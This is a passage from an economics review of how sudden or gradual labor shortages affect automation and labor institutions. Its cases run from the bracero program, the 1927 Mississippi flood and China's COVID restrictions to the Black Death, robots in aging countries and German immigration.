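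After the program ended, each additional percentage point in a crop's share of foreign labor was associated with 3.3 percent more patents per year, or 2.3 percent more when patents are weighted by how often later patents cite them. A typical crop had about four harvesting patents a year before 1965. An increase of one standard deviation in the foreign share, or 16 percentage points, corresponds to about two more per year. San's text gives this figure as seven, but that doesn't fit the estimates.

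The table combines San's patent counts, converted to yearly averages, with the findings of Clemens and colleagues on machines and production. The production findings compare states that had used many braceros with other states.

| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal labor, 1964 (%) | Machine available for the main hand labor | Production after the braceros left | Harvesting patents a year, 1948–64 | Harvesting patents a year, 1965–85 |
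|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 55 | no | large, lasting fall | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Celery | 32 | no | large, lasting fall | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cucumbers | 27 | no | large, lasting fall (pickling) | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Tomatoes | 26 | yes | small, brief fall | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Citrus | 22 | no | fall from 1962 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Sugar beets | 20 | yes, with limits | moderate fall | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Asparagus | 19 | no | large, lasting fall | 0.7 | 1.9 |
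| Strawberries | 14 | no | large, lasting fall (fresh) | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Cotton | 4 | yes | small, brief fall | 29.3 | 13.3 |

Patents rose for every crop in the table except sugar beets and cotton. These exceptions make sense, because beet growers already harvested by machine and cotton growers had nearly finished switching. But cotton's decline is so large that it could make the other crops look inventive by comparison. Even without cotton, patents rose more for the ten of San's 16 crops with the most foreign labor. Their total went from 12 patents a year to 24, while the total for the other five went from 26 to 30.

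Sixteen crops is a small sample, though, and some do not fit the pattern. Grapes had hardly any foreign labor, yet grape-harvesting patents rose from about one a year to more than six. The result also depends somewhat on the statistical method. A simpler regression that drops years without patents gives a statistically insignificant effect of 1.5 percent, instead of 3.3 percent.

San offers two stronger tests. The first uses as instruments whether a crop grew near the Mexican border and whether it grew in counties with many residents of Mexican origin in 1940. Such crops tended to use more braceros, and neither fact should have affected inventions differently after 1964 except through the loss of those workers. With both instruments, the estimate rises to 4.5 percent. The second compares tasks within the same crop and year. Patents increased more for labor-intensive tasks, such as harvesting,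 than for others, which a general boom in research on a crop could not easily explain.

Patents increased soon after the program ended, peaked within three or four years, and stayed high for at least 15 years. This supports the claim that losing workers spurs invention, in a case where the loss was never reversed. The increase in patents doesn't show that growers got machines they could use. Lettuce, which had the highest share of foreign labor of the 16 crops, gained only about one extra patent every four years.

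Growers also lost money. San finds that farmland lost value in counties that grew more exposed crops, relative to other counties, and only in states that had used braceros. San takes the fall as a sign that landowners did not expect the program to end. Despite the warnings of the early 1960s, growers may have hoped that Congress would extend the program again, as it had in 1961. Being forced to change how they farmed did not lead growers to a more profitable method that they had overlooked.

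### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the levees along the lower Mississippi, in the American South, broke in 145 places, and the river flooded 26,000 square miles. Many black farm workers and sharecroppers, who gave landowners part of the crop as rent, left and did not come back. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares how flooded and unflooded counties changed afterward.

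Tractors were available, and using them instead of mules and horses for planting and cultivation reduced the labor needed by about 30 percent, but few Southern planters had switched. One reason may be that nobody had a practical machine for picking cotton. A planter who needed every family for the harvest usually hired them for the whole year, so needing less labor in spring saved little money.

Planters first tried to stop workers from leaving. The Red Cross set up camps that housed 45 percent of the black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, and left local planters largely in charge of the camps. Guards forced black men to work on the levees and on planters' farms, and beat those who tried to leave. In one case, the National Guard whipped 21 workers for trying to escape. Planters could apply to the Red Cross to have their laborers sent back. One of the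 country's largest cotton plantations set up its own camp and brought its workers there by special train.

This treatment helped drive people away. Planters had kept workers partly by promising to protect them from other white people's violence, but after the camps, few black workers believed them. The *Chicago Defender*, a black newspaper, reported the abuses and listed jobs in Northern cities. People already displaced by the flood also had less to lose by moving on.

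Hornbeck and Naidu study 163 cotton-growing counties in four states, comparing each flooded county with unflooded ones in the same state that had similar figures before 1927. By 1930 the black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it remained lower for decades.

Machinery took longer to change. In 1930, farm equipment in flooded counties was worth about what the comparison with unflooded counties would predict. By 1940 it was worth about 46 percent more than predicted, after allowing for differences in geography. Flooded counties also gained more tractors, but tractors were still rare, and the difference was only one for every 25 farms. Planters acquired more mules and horses too. California tomato growers bought machines within two harvests of losing their workers, while the large increase in equipment on the Mississippi came between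 three and thirteen years after the flood. The census data don't allow a more exact date.

The gap between flooded counties and the others opened after the rebuilding was over and kept growing. This delay helps rule out the explanation that planters were replacing equipment destroyed by the flood with something newer. Replacement would have put flooded counties ahead at first, with the others catching up as their own equipment wore out.

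The delay also leaves more time for other events to affect the outcome. In the 1930s, New Deal farm programs may have pushed tenants off plantations and encouraged planters to mechanize. Hornbeck and Naidu get similar results when they control for New Deal spending in each county, though they acknowledge that the flood may have influenced where that money went. They also check counties near other large Southern rivers, which resembled the flooded counties in many ways but had no such flood. Those counties did not lose black residents or gain farm equipment relative to counties farther from those rivers.

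Another limitation is that the flooded counties' total population barely changed relative to other counties, because white people moved in as black people moved out. Planters lost black workers, whom they had been able to pay very little because these workers had few civil rights and found it hard to leave. The flood is therefore better evidence about what happens when labor suddenly becomes more expensive than about a labor shortage.

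Planters do not seem to have gained from the change. Hornbeck and Naidu find that the price of planters' land changed little or fell slightly in the years right after the flood. If the flood had pushed planters into a better way of farming, the price should have jumped as soon as buyers realized this. The finding fits the planters' efforts to keep their workers by force and resembles the loss in land values after the braceros left. In both cases, landowners bought machines because the arrangement they preferred was no longer available.

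### China's travel restrictions during COVID-19

The farming cases are old, and factory managers today have far more machines to choose from. Jiang and Li, in *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, study a shock to modern manufacturing. In 2021, about 290 million people from the Chinese countryside held non-farm jobs outside their home townships, many of them in factories and on building sites. From 2020 to 2022, the government's zero-COVID policy made travel hard for them. Everyone needed a green code on their phone to enter a workplace or use public transport. A yellow or red code meant one to two weeks in quarantine, and a few infections could close a whole industrial park without warning.

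This is close to the situation Leduc and Liu modeled, in which robots become attractive because their availability is certain. In a survey of 348 firms in early 2020, those in areas with more migrants were less likely to have reopened, had more absent workers and were more likely to have raised wages. They did not report more trouble with supplies or deliveries, so their main difficulty seems to have been finding workers.

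Jiang and Li compare 2,165 counties with different shares of migrants in their populations in 2015. They measure automation by the share of each county's patent applications that involve robots, from 2015 to 2024. After the pandemic began, robot patents became more common in counties with more migrants. An increase of one standard deviation in the migrant share was associated with an extra 0.077 percentage points in the robot share, or about a tenth of the county average of 0.79 percent. The total number of patents did not change, which suggests that inventors switched to robots from other things.

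The effect was modest in 2021, grew in 2022 and remained large afterwards. Jiang and Li argue that this timing rules out the possibility that engineers filed patents because they had nothing else to do during lockdowns. The timing would also fit if inventors need a year or two to develop something new.

Jiang and Li's most informative result comes from dividing the counties in half by the share of the population that had a job in 2015. In the half with higher employment, where few local people were free to replace the migrants, each additional point of migrant share raised the robot share by 0.103 points. In the other half, the effect was 0.015 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Dividing the counties by unemployment gives similar results. These differences fit the explanation that firms turned to robots because they could not find anyone to hire. However, judging by the reported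 standard errors, the difference between the halves is barely statistically significant when counties are divided by employment and just short of significant when they are divided by unemployment.

Jiang and Li also test whether counties with many migrants were already different from other counties. They track where each county's migrants came from and use phone data to find which of those cities had unusually large drops in departures. Counties whose migrants came from such cities had more robot patents by three of four measures. This is useful evidence because a lockdown hundreds of miles away should affect a county's interest in robots only by keeping the county's migrant workers at home. But the phone data begin in 2019, so they cover only one year before the pandemic.

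The study has several weaknesses. First, it is unclear how many workers went missing. In the household survey that Jiang and Li use, the share of people who had worked away from their hometown in the past year fell by more than half, from 26.7 percent in 2018 to 12.2 percent in 2020. The official count of migrant workers fell by 5.17 million in 2020, less than 2 percent, and began growing again in 2021. The two sources define migrants differently, and an annual count can hide a few months in which factories were half empty. Even so, the shocks they measure differ greatly in size. If the official figures are closer to the truth, robot patents rose most after the number of migrants had started to recover, and fear of the next lockdown may have mattered more than an actual shortage of workers.

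The size of the effect is also unclear. Jiang and Li give the standard deviation of the migrant share as 1.229 percentage points in their discussion of patents and 4.58 in their discussion of the firm survey. The figures may differ because the firms come from a different set of places. But using the larger figure for patents would change the effect from 0.077 points to 0.29, which is more than a third of the average robot share.

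The effect is also not visible in the simplest comparison. The robot share of patents rose from 0.845 to 0.904 percent in counties with many migrants, and slightly more, from 0.683 to 0.750 percent, in counties with few. The number of robot patents did grow faster in counties with many migrants, and comparing two halves of the country ignores most of the differences in exposure. Still, the main result appears only in a regression that uses those differences.

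The study's biggest problem is that it relies mostly on patents. Jiang and Li write that the investments behind the patents are durable and unlikely to be reversed, but patent counts can't show whether anyone went back to using workers. A patent also records where the inventing company is based, which may be far from the factory that is short of staff.

Jiang and Li have some evidence on machines. The number of robots installed each year in China nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022, while it stagnated in the rest of the world. But Chinese exports rose by about 30 percent in 2021 alone, and factories with that many orders might have bought robots anyway. Counties that had exported more before the pandemic did not shift further toward robot patents, but Jiang and Li acknowledge that this comparison can't capture new export business won during the pandemic. They also find that listed companies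 in counties with many migrants had more fixed assets per employee after 2020. That figure includes buildings as well as robots, and it rises whenever a company loses staff, even if the company buys nothing.

Jiang and Li misreport the bracero study. They say the sudden loss of workers did not lead to new technology, and they treat China as an exception that needs explaining. Clemens and colleagues found that the loss did lead to new technology, and San also cites their work as evidence that scarce labor encourages farmers to adopt machines. The bracero and Chinese episodes therefore agree more than Jiang and Li suggest. Jiang and Li's result also fits the reverse case they cite, a study by Danzer and co-authors in which extra immigrants reduced automation patents in Germany.

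### When losing workers speeds up automation

These cases suggest that employers automate quickly after losing workers only if they can already buy a machine that does enough of the job. Tractors were little help to planters who still needed all their workers for the harvest, and the tomato harvester was too rough for tomatoes sold fresh, about a fifth of the crop. Inventors may start developing the missing machines within a few years, but lettuce growers could not wait for them.

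For a labor shortage to speed up automation, employers must also have some automation left to do. By 1964 cotton growers had bought most of the machines they were going to buy, so losing the remaining braceros could not change much nationally. The response should be largest in industries where a machine works but most employers have not bought it, perhaps because workers are still cheap enough.

For a labor shortage to speed up automation, employers must also lack an easier alternative. Chinese counties with spare workers showed no clear shift toward robots. Mississippi planters tried to keep their workers by force, and many California growers planted less. Employers with such options may delay buying a machine or never buy one, even if it works well. All these producers could still sell what they made, which is not true in every crisis.

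None of these studies shows that a sudden loss of workers leads to more automation than a gradual loss of the same size. They compare places that lost many workers with places that lost few or none. The best evidence about speed is still the contrast between tomatoes and cotton, but that comparison is limited because the two crops had different machines. The choice of cases may also exaggerate the effect, because economists are less likely to study a loss of workers that changed nothing. The end of the bracero program attracted study partly because people had been saying since the 1960s that it led growers to mechanize the tomato harvest.

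## Historical comparison: how labor laws changed after mass deaths

Mississippi planters tried to keep their workers by force before they bought tractors. Employers who lose workers can also ask the government to hold wages down and stop the remaining workers from leaving. Such laws affect the cost of labor and therefore how much money a machine would save. The largest test of how labor laws change after a loss of workers is the Black Death, an epidemic of bubonic plague that reached Sicily in 1347 and spread across Europe over the next five years.

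### Deaths and wages

*The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a survey of the research, puts the death toll at 30 to 50 percent of the population and also cites estimates of 40 to 60 percent. The average across 274 places with records is 40 percent. England lost about 55 percent of its people, while Central Europe lost 20 to 35 percent. Venice and Florence lost about 60 percent, but Milan lost relatively few. Across cities, the death rate had no clear relation to population, density or access to trade, which makes the plague a useful natural experiment. It also left land, buildings and livestock intact, so each survivor had more to work with.

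In England, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) at first fell by about 20 percent in two years. Prices rose by 27 percent between 1348 and 1350, which would have cut real wages by 21 percent if pay in coin had stayed the same. Real wages then rose strongly until the mid-fifteenth century and fell again as the population recovered. In Florence, by contrast, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 percent between 1348 and 1350.

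Historians disagree about how much better off English workers became. The wage figures come from large building projects and large farms, and record daily rather than yearly pay. Ian Blanchard estimates that people cut their working year from 264 days to between 200 and 210 because they could afford more leisure. If so, daily pay had to rise by more than a quarter before yearly earnings rose. John Hatcher doubts that the shorter year was a choice, and thinks the average farm laborer could not have found 250 days of work at the recorded rates. Output per person also rose less than wages did, perhaps because the plague had disrupted trade.

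### Laws to hold wages down

The English government responded quickly with the Ordinance of Labourers of 1349, which required workers to accept the wages that had been customary before the plague and barred them from leaving an employer before their term was up. Parliament reinforced these rules in the Statute of Labourers of 1351. France passed a comparable law the same year. Florence let wages rise in the city but not in the countryside, and fined people who left their farms to look for other work.

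Jedwab and colleagues judge that the English limits were highly effective in the 1350s and less so afterwards, but the evidence for the early success is not conclusive. Building projects had stopped, so builders' pay might have stayed flat for a while even without a law. Samuel Cohn sees the many fines in the court records as a sign of failure, because workers thought a small fine was worth paying for a much better contract. But the fines also show that officials were catching people, and they don't show how many others stayed put for fear of punishment.

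The laws were hard to sustain because each landlord wanted the others to obey them but had reason to break them. A landlord who paid the legal wage while a neighbor paid more could lose the harvest. Cities competed for people too. Orvieto, in Italy, offered immigrants citizenship and ten years free of taxes and military service.

Wage limits can give employers less reason to buy labor-saving equipment if they can still find workers at the legal wage, but more reason if they can't, because the jobs would otherwise stay unfilled.

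### Serfdom declined in the west and grew in the east

In 1300, many rural Europeans were serfs, who could not leave their lord's land without permission and owed the lord labor or other dues. England had about 2 million serfs, roughly half its population. By 1400 it had about 1 million, or 35 percent of the population, and by 1500 only a few thousand. Mark Bailey, who studied 28 English manors, attributes the decline mainly to people moving away, and less to formal grants of freedom and peasant resistance.

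East of Germany, landlords introduced serfdom or made it harsher, mostly after 1500, and it lasted into the nineteenth century. Scarce labor therefore can't have had the same effect on serfdom everywhere.

Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that labor scarcity encourages serfdom. When land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers can demand high wages, so landlords gain a lot by denying them that freedom. His argument fits eastern Europe but not England, where serfdom was widespread when labor was abundant and disappeared after labor became scarce. Other historians, such as Michael Postan, argued that scarcity instead gave peasants the bargaining power to escape serfdom. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that population alone could not explain why eastern and western Europe diverged, and argued that the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants.

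*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines these arguments in a model. A landlord can spend money on "guns", which stand for guards, friendly courts and other means of force. A worker who refuses the landlord's terms gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the worker's best alternative, such as a job in town, and g is the harm the landlord can do before the worker gets away. Spending more on guns raises g, which lets the landlord offer worse terms.

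The landlord pays the worker only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability a. This probability rises with the worker's effort. An extra unit of force saves the landlord one unit of pay each time the work succeeds, so the landlord adds force until the expected saving equals the cost of the last unit:

a = ηχ′(g)

Here χ′(g) is how fast the cost of force rises, and η is higher where laws and institutions make force expensive. The equation implies that landlords use more force when they want more effort. The effort they want depends on Px − ū, the value of successful work minus the value of the worker's alternative.

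When fewer people farm, crops sell for more, which encourages landlords to force laborers to work for them. But towns and rival landlords also offer laborers more, and this discourages force. The invented figures below show how the same plague can either increase or reduce coercion.

| | Before the plague | After, with towns nearby | After, with no towns nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of successful work (Px) | 100 | 130 | 130 |
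| Value of the worker's alternative (ū) | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Difference | 60 | 50 | 85 |
| Landlord's use of force | | falls | rises |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that eastern Europe resembled the last column, because it had few strong cities and western Europeans were buying its grain. In their model, political power affects how easily landlords can use force and what alternatives workers have. Landlords who control the courts can use force more easily, and those who control the towns can block the main place workers could escape to. The model doesn't include machines, so it can't be used to predict whether a landlord who fails to coerce workers will replace them with machines.

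### Does a larger loss of workers end coercion?

Another explanation is that fewer people died in the east. Gingerich and Vogler (2021), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, argue that landlords can keep an agreement not to hire each other's workers when few workers die, but that the temptation to break it is too strong when very many die. If so, serfdom should have ended where the plague was severe and survived where it was mild.

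Gingerich and Vogler test this in German-speaking Europe, where the plague devastated much of the west and southwest but left many eastern towns almost untouched. They score each place's exposure by adding up the death rates of all recorded outbreaks, giving less weight to those farther away. They then compare 397 electoral districts of the German Empire, founded in 1871, controlling for medieval town density, elevation, and distance to ports, rivers and trade cities.

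Land was more equally divided in districts with greater exposure. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a 0.04 to 0.06 drop in the Gini coefficient of landholding, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1. The vote for the Conservative Party, which defended the landed nobility, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower in 1871. Greater exposure was also associated with a lower Nazi vote in 1930 and 1932.

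These outcomes came more than five centuries after the plague, and the evidence on the steps in between is more limited. Among 325 towns, those with greater exposure to the plague were more likely to introduce elections for mayors, councils or other local offices between 1300 and 1500. Adding control variables reduces the sample to 86 towns, and the result is then statistically significant at the 5 percent level in three of five versions. Gingerich and Vogler have no medieval figures on serfdom for their statistical tests, so they use Prussian data from 1816 to 1819, after Prussia had abolished serfdom. They find that agricultural servants' share of the population, which averaged about 9 percent, was 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure.

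Another problem is that exposure varied largely from west to east, and the two regions of Germany differed in other ways. Gingerich and Vogler's main results hold up when they control for medieval borders and for whether a district was in Prussia, which makes a simple regional difference a less likely explanation. But Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, attribute the split between eastern and western German cities after the plague to earlier political differences. The cities had developed similarly before the plague, although political power was more fragmented in the west. Afterward, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the west, and self-government advanced only in the west.

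Estonia provides a direct test of whether a large enough loss of workers ends coercion. A plague there killed an estimated 57 percent of the population between 1710 and 1712, about as large a share as the Black Death killed in England. A small German-speaking nobility owned most of the land, controlled access to the towns and cooperated in returning runaway serfs. Raster's *Contagious coercion* (2023) uses registers of serfs' obligations to compare manors that lost many people with manors that lost few.

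Serfs owed more labor on manors that lost more people. Across 460 manors, a one standard deviation larger loss was associated with about 8 percent more days of labor per unit of land in 1732. Using recorded plague deaths as an instrument raises the figure to about 20 percent, with a wide margin of error. Land had become plentiful, so in a free market tenants should have owed less labor for it. Raster finds smaller increases after the plagues of 1605–6 and 1657, and a stronger effect where serfs had fewer alternatives.

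Estonia therefore counts against the idea that a large enough loss of workers ends coercion by itself. It supports Acemoglu and Wolitzky's view that coercion depends on whether workers have somewhere else to go. But it can't settle why eastern and western Europe diverged in the Middle Ages, because nobody has reliable death rates for the Black Death in eastern Europe. If the plague was mild there, the size of the loss may still explain part of the difference.

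Gingerich and Vogler think an epidemic must kill a large share of working-age adults to change labor institutions in this way, so they do not expect most epidemics to do so. They exclude both COVID-19 and the influenza of 1918, which killed about 2 percent of people in the countries it reached.

### Sheep, books and irrigation

The best-documented way landlords saved labor after the Black Death was to replace grain with sheep, which need fewer workers. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, and areas with many deserted villages came to specialize in grazing. Deaths were only part of the cause. Jedwab and colleagues report that counties with *lower* death rates had more deserted villages, probably because people left for better wages elsewhere.

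The landlords were using their land for something that needed less work, much as some California growers changed crops when they lost the braceros. This was not automation, because no machine took over the plowing or reaping.

The evidence that the plague led to labor-saving machines is much weaker. Gingerich and Vogler argue that free workers moved to towns and had more to spend, which encouraged new methods of making textiles and printing with movable type, but none of their tests measures technology. Book production per person rose after the plague, even before the printing press, so there may have been a growing market for a faster method. Printing would then have been a response to more customers as well as to expensive scribes. It also arrived roughly a century after the first outbreak.

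Other changes could have helped or hindered the adoption of new machines. Lower interest rates would have made equipment cheaper to finance, but historians dispute whether the plague caused the long decline in rates. Craft guilds, which limited who could practice a trade, seem to have become more active. Sheilagh Ogilvie's database, which is not a random sample, has 943 observations of guild activity for the fourteenth century and 1,753 for the fifteenth. Some economists think guilds blocked labor-saving methods, while others credit them with spreading skills.

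In Egypt, losing workers led people to abandon a technology. Farming there depended on irrigation works that needed constant upkeep. Stuart Borsch argues that the plague left too few people to maintain them, so fields flooded and harvests shrank. Real wages in Cairo fell. The abandonment fits Acemoglu's theory, which predicts that labor shortages discourage technologies that make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

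### What centuries of evidence can't show about speed

Governments changed the law within a year or two of the Black Death, but working conditions changed much more slowly. Serfs' share of the English population fell by 15 percentage points between 1300 and 1400, and by almost 35 points in the next century. Eastern landlords mostly tightened serfdom more than 150 years after the plague. Even in Estonia, the registers Raster uses date from 20 to 30 years after each epidemic. Wars, new rulers and the growth of trade had time to affect all these outcomes.

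The plague kept coming back, and in many places the population did not begin to recover until about 1450. The Black Death therefore began a century of scarce labor rather than a brief shortage. No comparable region lost the same share of its people gradually, so we can't tell from this history whether a sudden loss changes institutions more than a slow one.

Serfdom did not return to England when workers became plentiful again in the sixteenth century. Domar's argument suggests a simpler explanation for this than lock-in. Wages were falling, so landlords could hire free workers cheaply and had little to gain from bringing serfdom back.

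## Long-run data: automation under aging and rising wages

Workers have become scarce over decades in many modern economies, though no region has gradually lost as many people as Europe lost to the Black Death. The amount and pace of automation in these milder cases are the benchmark for judging the effect of shocks.

### Aging and industrial robots

In 2014 the United States had 8.4 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) attributes much of the difference between countries to aging.

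Their explanation depends on which workers become scarce. People under about 55 do most of the factory work that takes strength and dexterity, while older people are more likely to work in offices and services. As a population ages, factories therefore run short of production workers even if the total number of workers stays the same. The shortage raises production workers' wages, which makes robots a better investment. In their model, scarcity always encourages automation because machines completely replace workers in one task after another. Scarcity does not always have this effect in Acemoglu's more general theory.

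Acemoglu and Restrepo measure aging as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the number of people aged 56 or over for each person aged 21 to 55, using United Nations forecasts for the later years. The ratio rises by 0.51 in Germany and 0.28 in the United States. They then estimate how the growth of robots between 1993 and 2014 depended on aging in 60 countries:

yearly increase in robots per thousand workers = β × aging + effect of other factors

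The other factors include region, income, population, schooling and the age structure in 1990. The estimate of β is 0.73. If the ratio rises by 0.2 more in one country than in another, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, the first country adds about 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year. Over 21 years that comes to three robots per thousand workers, which is about as many as the average country added and half the difference between German and American robot adoption.

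Aging alone accounts for 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of close to half, which is nearer to the 48 percent that aging and region account for together. Neither figure shows that aging caused the variation. Technology could also affect a country's age structure, for example if a country with many well-paid factory jobs attracts young immigrants.

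Acemoglu and Restrepo use birth rates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrument for aging. Parents' choices in the 1950s largely determined how many middle-aged workers there would be in 2000, and parents did not make those choices with robots in mind. With this instrument, the estimate of β rises slightly, to 0.78. When countries with more manufacturing are given more weight, aging explains about 80 percent of the gap between Germany and the United States instead of half.

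Relative to other goods, aging countries imported more of nearly every type of automatic factory machinery, but not more computers, vending machines or manual machine tools. This suggests that they were not just adopting more technology of every kind. The effect of aging on robot installations was also larger in industries that rely on middle-aged workers. If the age ratio rises by 0.1, the chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals industry installs 0.25 more robots per thousand workers a year, and the textile industry only 0.05 more.

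Acemoglu and Restrepo found no relation between population growth and robot adoption once they controlled for aging. Their study therefore concerns a scarcity of one kind of worker rather than of people in general. It also provides more evidence on rising wages than on unfilled jobs.

Robotics invention also responded to aging. A difference in aging as large as that between Germany and the United States is associated with a 24 percent larger share of robotics among a country's US patents, and with a share of robots in its exports of industrial goods that is twice as large. Germany and Japan made and exported more than 80 percent of the 381,000 robots installed worldwide in 2017. If aging in those two countries made robots better or cheaper for everyone, comparing countries misses that part of the effect.

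Acemoglu and Restrepo also test the idea across 722 local labor markets in the United States. They lack local counts of robots, so they record whether each area has a robot integrator, a company that installs, programs and maintains robots for others. About 20 percent of areas do. In a simple comparison, a rise of 0.1 in the age ratio raises the chance of having an integrator by about 1.5 percentage points, though this result is only borderline statistically significant. When they use birth rates as an instrument, the same rise increases the chance by 6.5 points.

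People move between American towns much more easily than between countries, so an area with good factory jobs can attract both young workers and robots. This would hide the effect of aging in a simple comparison, which is a good reason to prefer the larger estimate. But the local evidence then depends almost entirely on the instrument. Areas that had many births in the 1950s may differ from others in ways that affect robot adoption, and a statistical test rejects the instruments unless the regression also controls for factors such as income, education and urbanization.

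### Japan, South Korea and artificial intelligence

Japan and South Korea are aging countries with many robots, but they contribute less to this evidence than one might expect. Acemoglu and Restrepo leave Japan out of the main robot regression because the industry federation that collects the figures counted other specialized machines as Japanese robots until 2000, so the numbers before and after are not comparable. South Korea is in the sample, but it is both aging fastest and adding the most robots, and a single country like that can make a relationship look stronger than it is. When Acemoglu and Restrepo limit its influence in several ways, the estimates are sometimes smaller but always statistically significant.

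The results for robots may not apply to AI. Faster-aging countries did not produce a larger share of patents in software or computers, and in some tests they produced a smaller one. A possible reason, based on the model, is that aging makes factory workers scarce but office and service workers more plentiful, which lowers wages in office and service work. Much of what AI now does is office work, so by the same logic an aging workforce could reduce the incentive to automate that work, at least until the older workers retire.

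Aging could also encourage automation by making it cheaper to finance. In Wabenga Yango's model (*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, 2026), people who expect to live longer save more, which lowers interest rates and increases the amount of capital in the economy. In the earlier worked example, halving the discount rate from 20 to 10 percent lowers the break-even wage for the 100,000 machine from 45,000 to 35,000, even if workers are no harder to find. The break-even wage for the AI software, which costs only 5,000 to set up, falls only from 43,000 to 42,500, so cheaper capital favors robots over software. The model treats longer lives and better AI as separate shocks, so it doesn't estimate how much aging speeds up the adoption of AI.

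### Low-skill wages and the invention of machines

Aging is only one reason labor becomes expensive. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of wages in general across 3,236 firms that invent machinery. These firms produced more than half of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011, counting only inventions that a firm sought to protect in at least two countries.

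Companies that design industrial machines mostly sell them to other companies, often abroad, so their incentive to invent labor-saving machines depends on the wages their customers pay. Suppose two Swedish firms make packing machines, and one sells mainly in Germany and the other mainly in the United States. If wages for low-skilled workers rise in Germany, the first firm has more to gain from inventing a machine that replaces packers. Hémous and colleagues make this comparison for firms across 41 countries, using where each firm patented in earlier years to infer where it sells. Because they compare firms based in the same country in the same year, events in Sweden can't explain the difference between the two Swedish firms.

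The estimated elasticity is between 2 and 5, meaning that a 1 percent rise in low-skill wages leads to 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. The same firms' other machinery patents, such as those for energy efficiency, did not respond. The effect is large, but it applies only when low-skill wages rise alone. Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by a similar amount, probably because automated machinery needs skilled people to run it. If all wages rise together, as they tend to when a country grows richer, the two effects should roughly cancel.

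Wages may also rise because demand is booming, which could encourage invention for other reasons. Hémous and colleagues argue that once they control for high-skill wages, the remaining variation in wages comes mostly from regulation and the supply of workers. That is plausible but hard to prove, so it helps that they find similar effects when governments change labor costs directly. Higher minimum wages led to more automation patents. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms pushed more people into the labor market and lowered labor costs, especially for low-skilled work. Foreign machine makers that depended more on German customers then produced fewer automation inventions than those less dependent on them.

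The main regressions assume a two-year delay between a change in wages and the resulting patents, so the elasticity measures the size of the response but not its speed. Hémous and colleagues point out that adoption and invention work over different periods. Adoption of a machine stops once every firm has one, but an invention can lead to further inventions. This is one way a temporary rise in wages might have lasting effects.

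As with aging, it is unclear how much of this applies to AI, which can do some of the work of highly paid people. *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, says the researchers want more work on whether rising high-skill wages encourage AI development.

### What happened when Germany gained workers

If labor shortages encourage automation, an influx of workers should discourage it. About 2.5 million people of German descent moved to Germany from eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006, after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Most took low-skilled manual jobs. At first they could settle where they liked, and many chose manufacturing areas. From 1996 most West German states assigned new arrivals to places by quota, and anyone who left within three years lost welfare benefits.

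The quotas did not depend on local job markets, which makes the policy a useful natural experiment. *Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) compares 127 regions that received different numbers of people relative to their low-skilled workforce. The average region gained 12.4 percent by this measure while the quotas applied, so for most regions the change was a gradual one or two percent a year.

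A 10 percent increase in the low-skilled workforce lowered the share of automation in a region's patents by about 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 27 percent. For a typical region, that means 2.5 fewer automation patents a year out of about 24. The number of other patents hardly changed. Most of the decline came from large manufacturers, which employ many low-skilled workers and can use their own inventions.

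Wages did not fall measurably, probably because unions and regulation kept them steady. Employment and unemployment both rose. Firms seem to have invented less automation because they could find workers, not because labor had become cheaper. This makes the study more relevant to labor shortages than the studies of aging and wages are. The result also fits the bracero case, in which farms mechanized without a visible rise in wages.

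There is only weak evidence for Danzer and colleagues' report that a larger low-skilled workforce reduces automation patenting only in tight labor markets. In regions they class as tight, a 10 percent larger low-skilled workforce reduced manufacturers' automation patents, as a share of all patents, by 4.4 percentage points. In the other regions, the estimated reduction is 0.8 points and could easily be zero. But when they test the two groups together, the difference between them is not statistically significant.

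The definition of tight labor markets is also inconsistent. The text describes them as places where workers are scarce, but the notes to the results define them as regions with *above*-median unemployment. If the notes are right, the effect was stronger where more people were looking for work, which would reverse the conclusion. The notes may be wrong, however. Regions with high wages also responded more than regions with low wages, which fits the idea that scarcity matters.

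The timing is uncertain too. In the 2024 version, the effect was largest in the fourth year after the quotas began and then faded toward zero. In an earlier version, *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation* (2020), it peaked two years after immigration. Both figures are close to the three or four years that patents took to peak after the braceros left. Most research projects take about two years to reach a patent application, so inventors may not be able to respond much faster, however suddenly the number of workers changes.

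German manufacturers invented less automation technology when workers became easier to find, so earlier scarcity had not locked them into inventing it. This does not show that they scrapped machines already in use. The effect may have faded because fewer immigrants arrived each year as the policy went on.

### AT&T's telephone operators

Even strong pressure to automate can take decades to have its full effect. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business for a century, employed operators to connect each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this work, but AT&T first offered dial service in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain the delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

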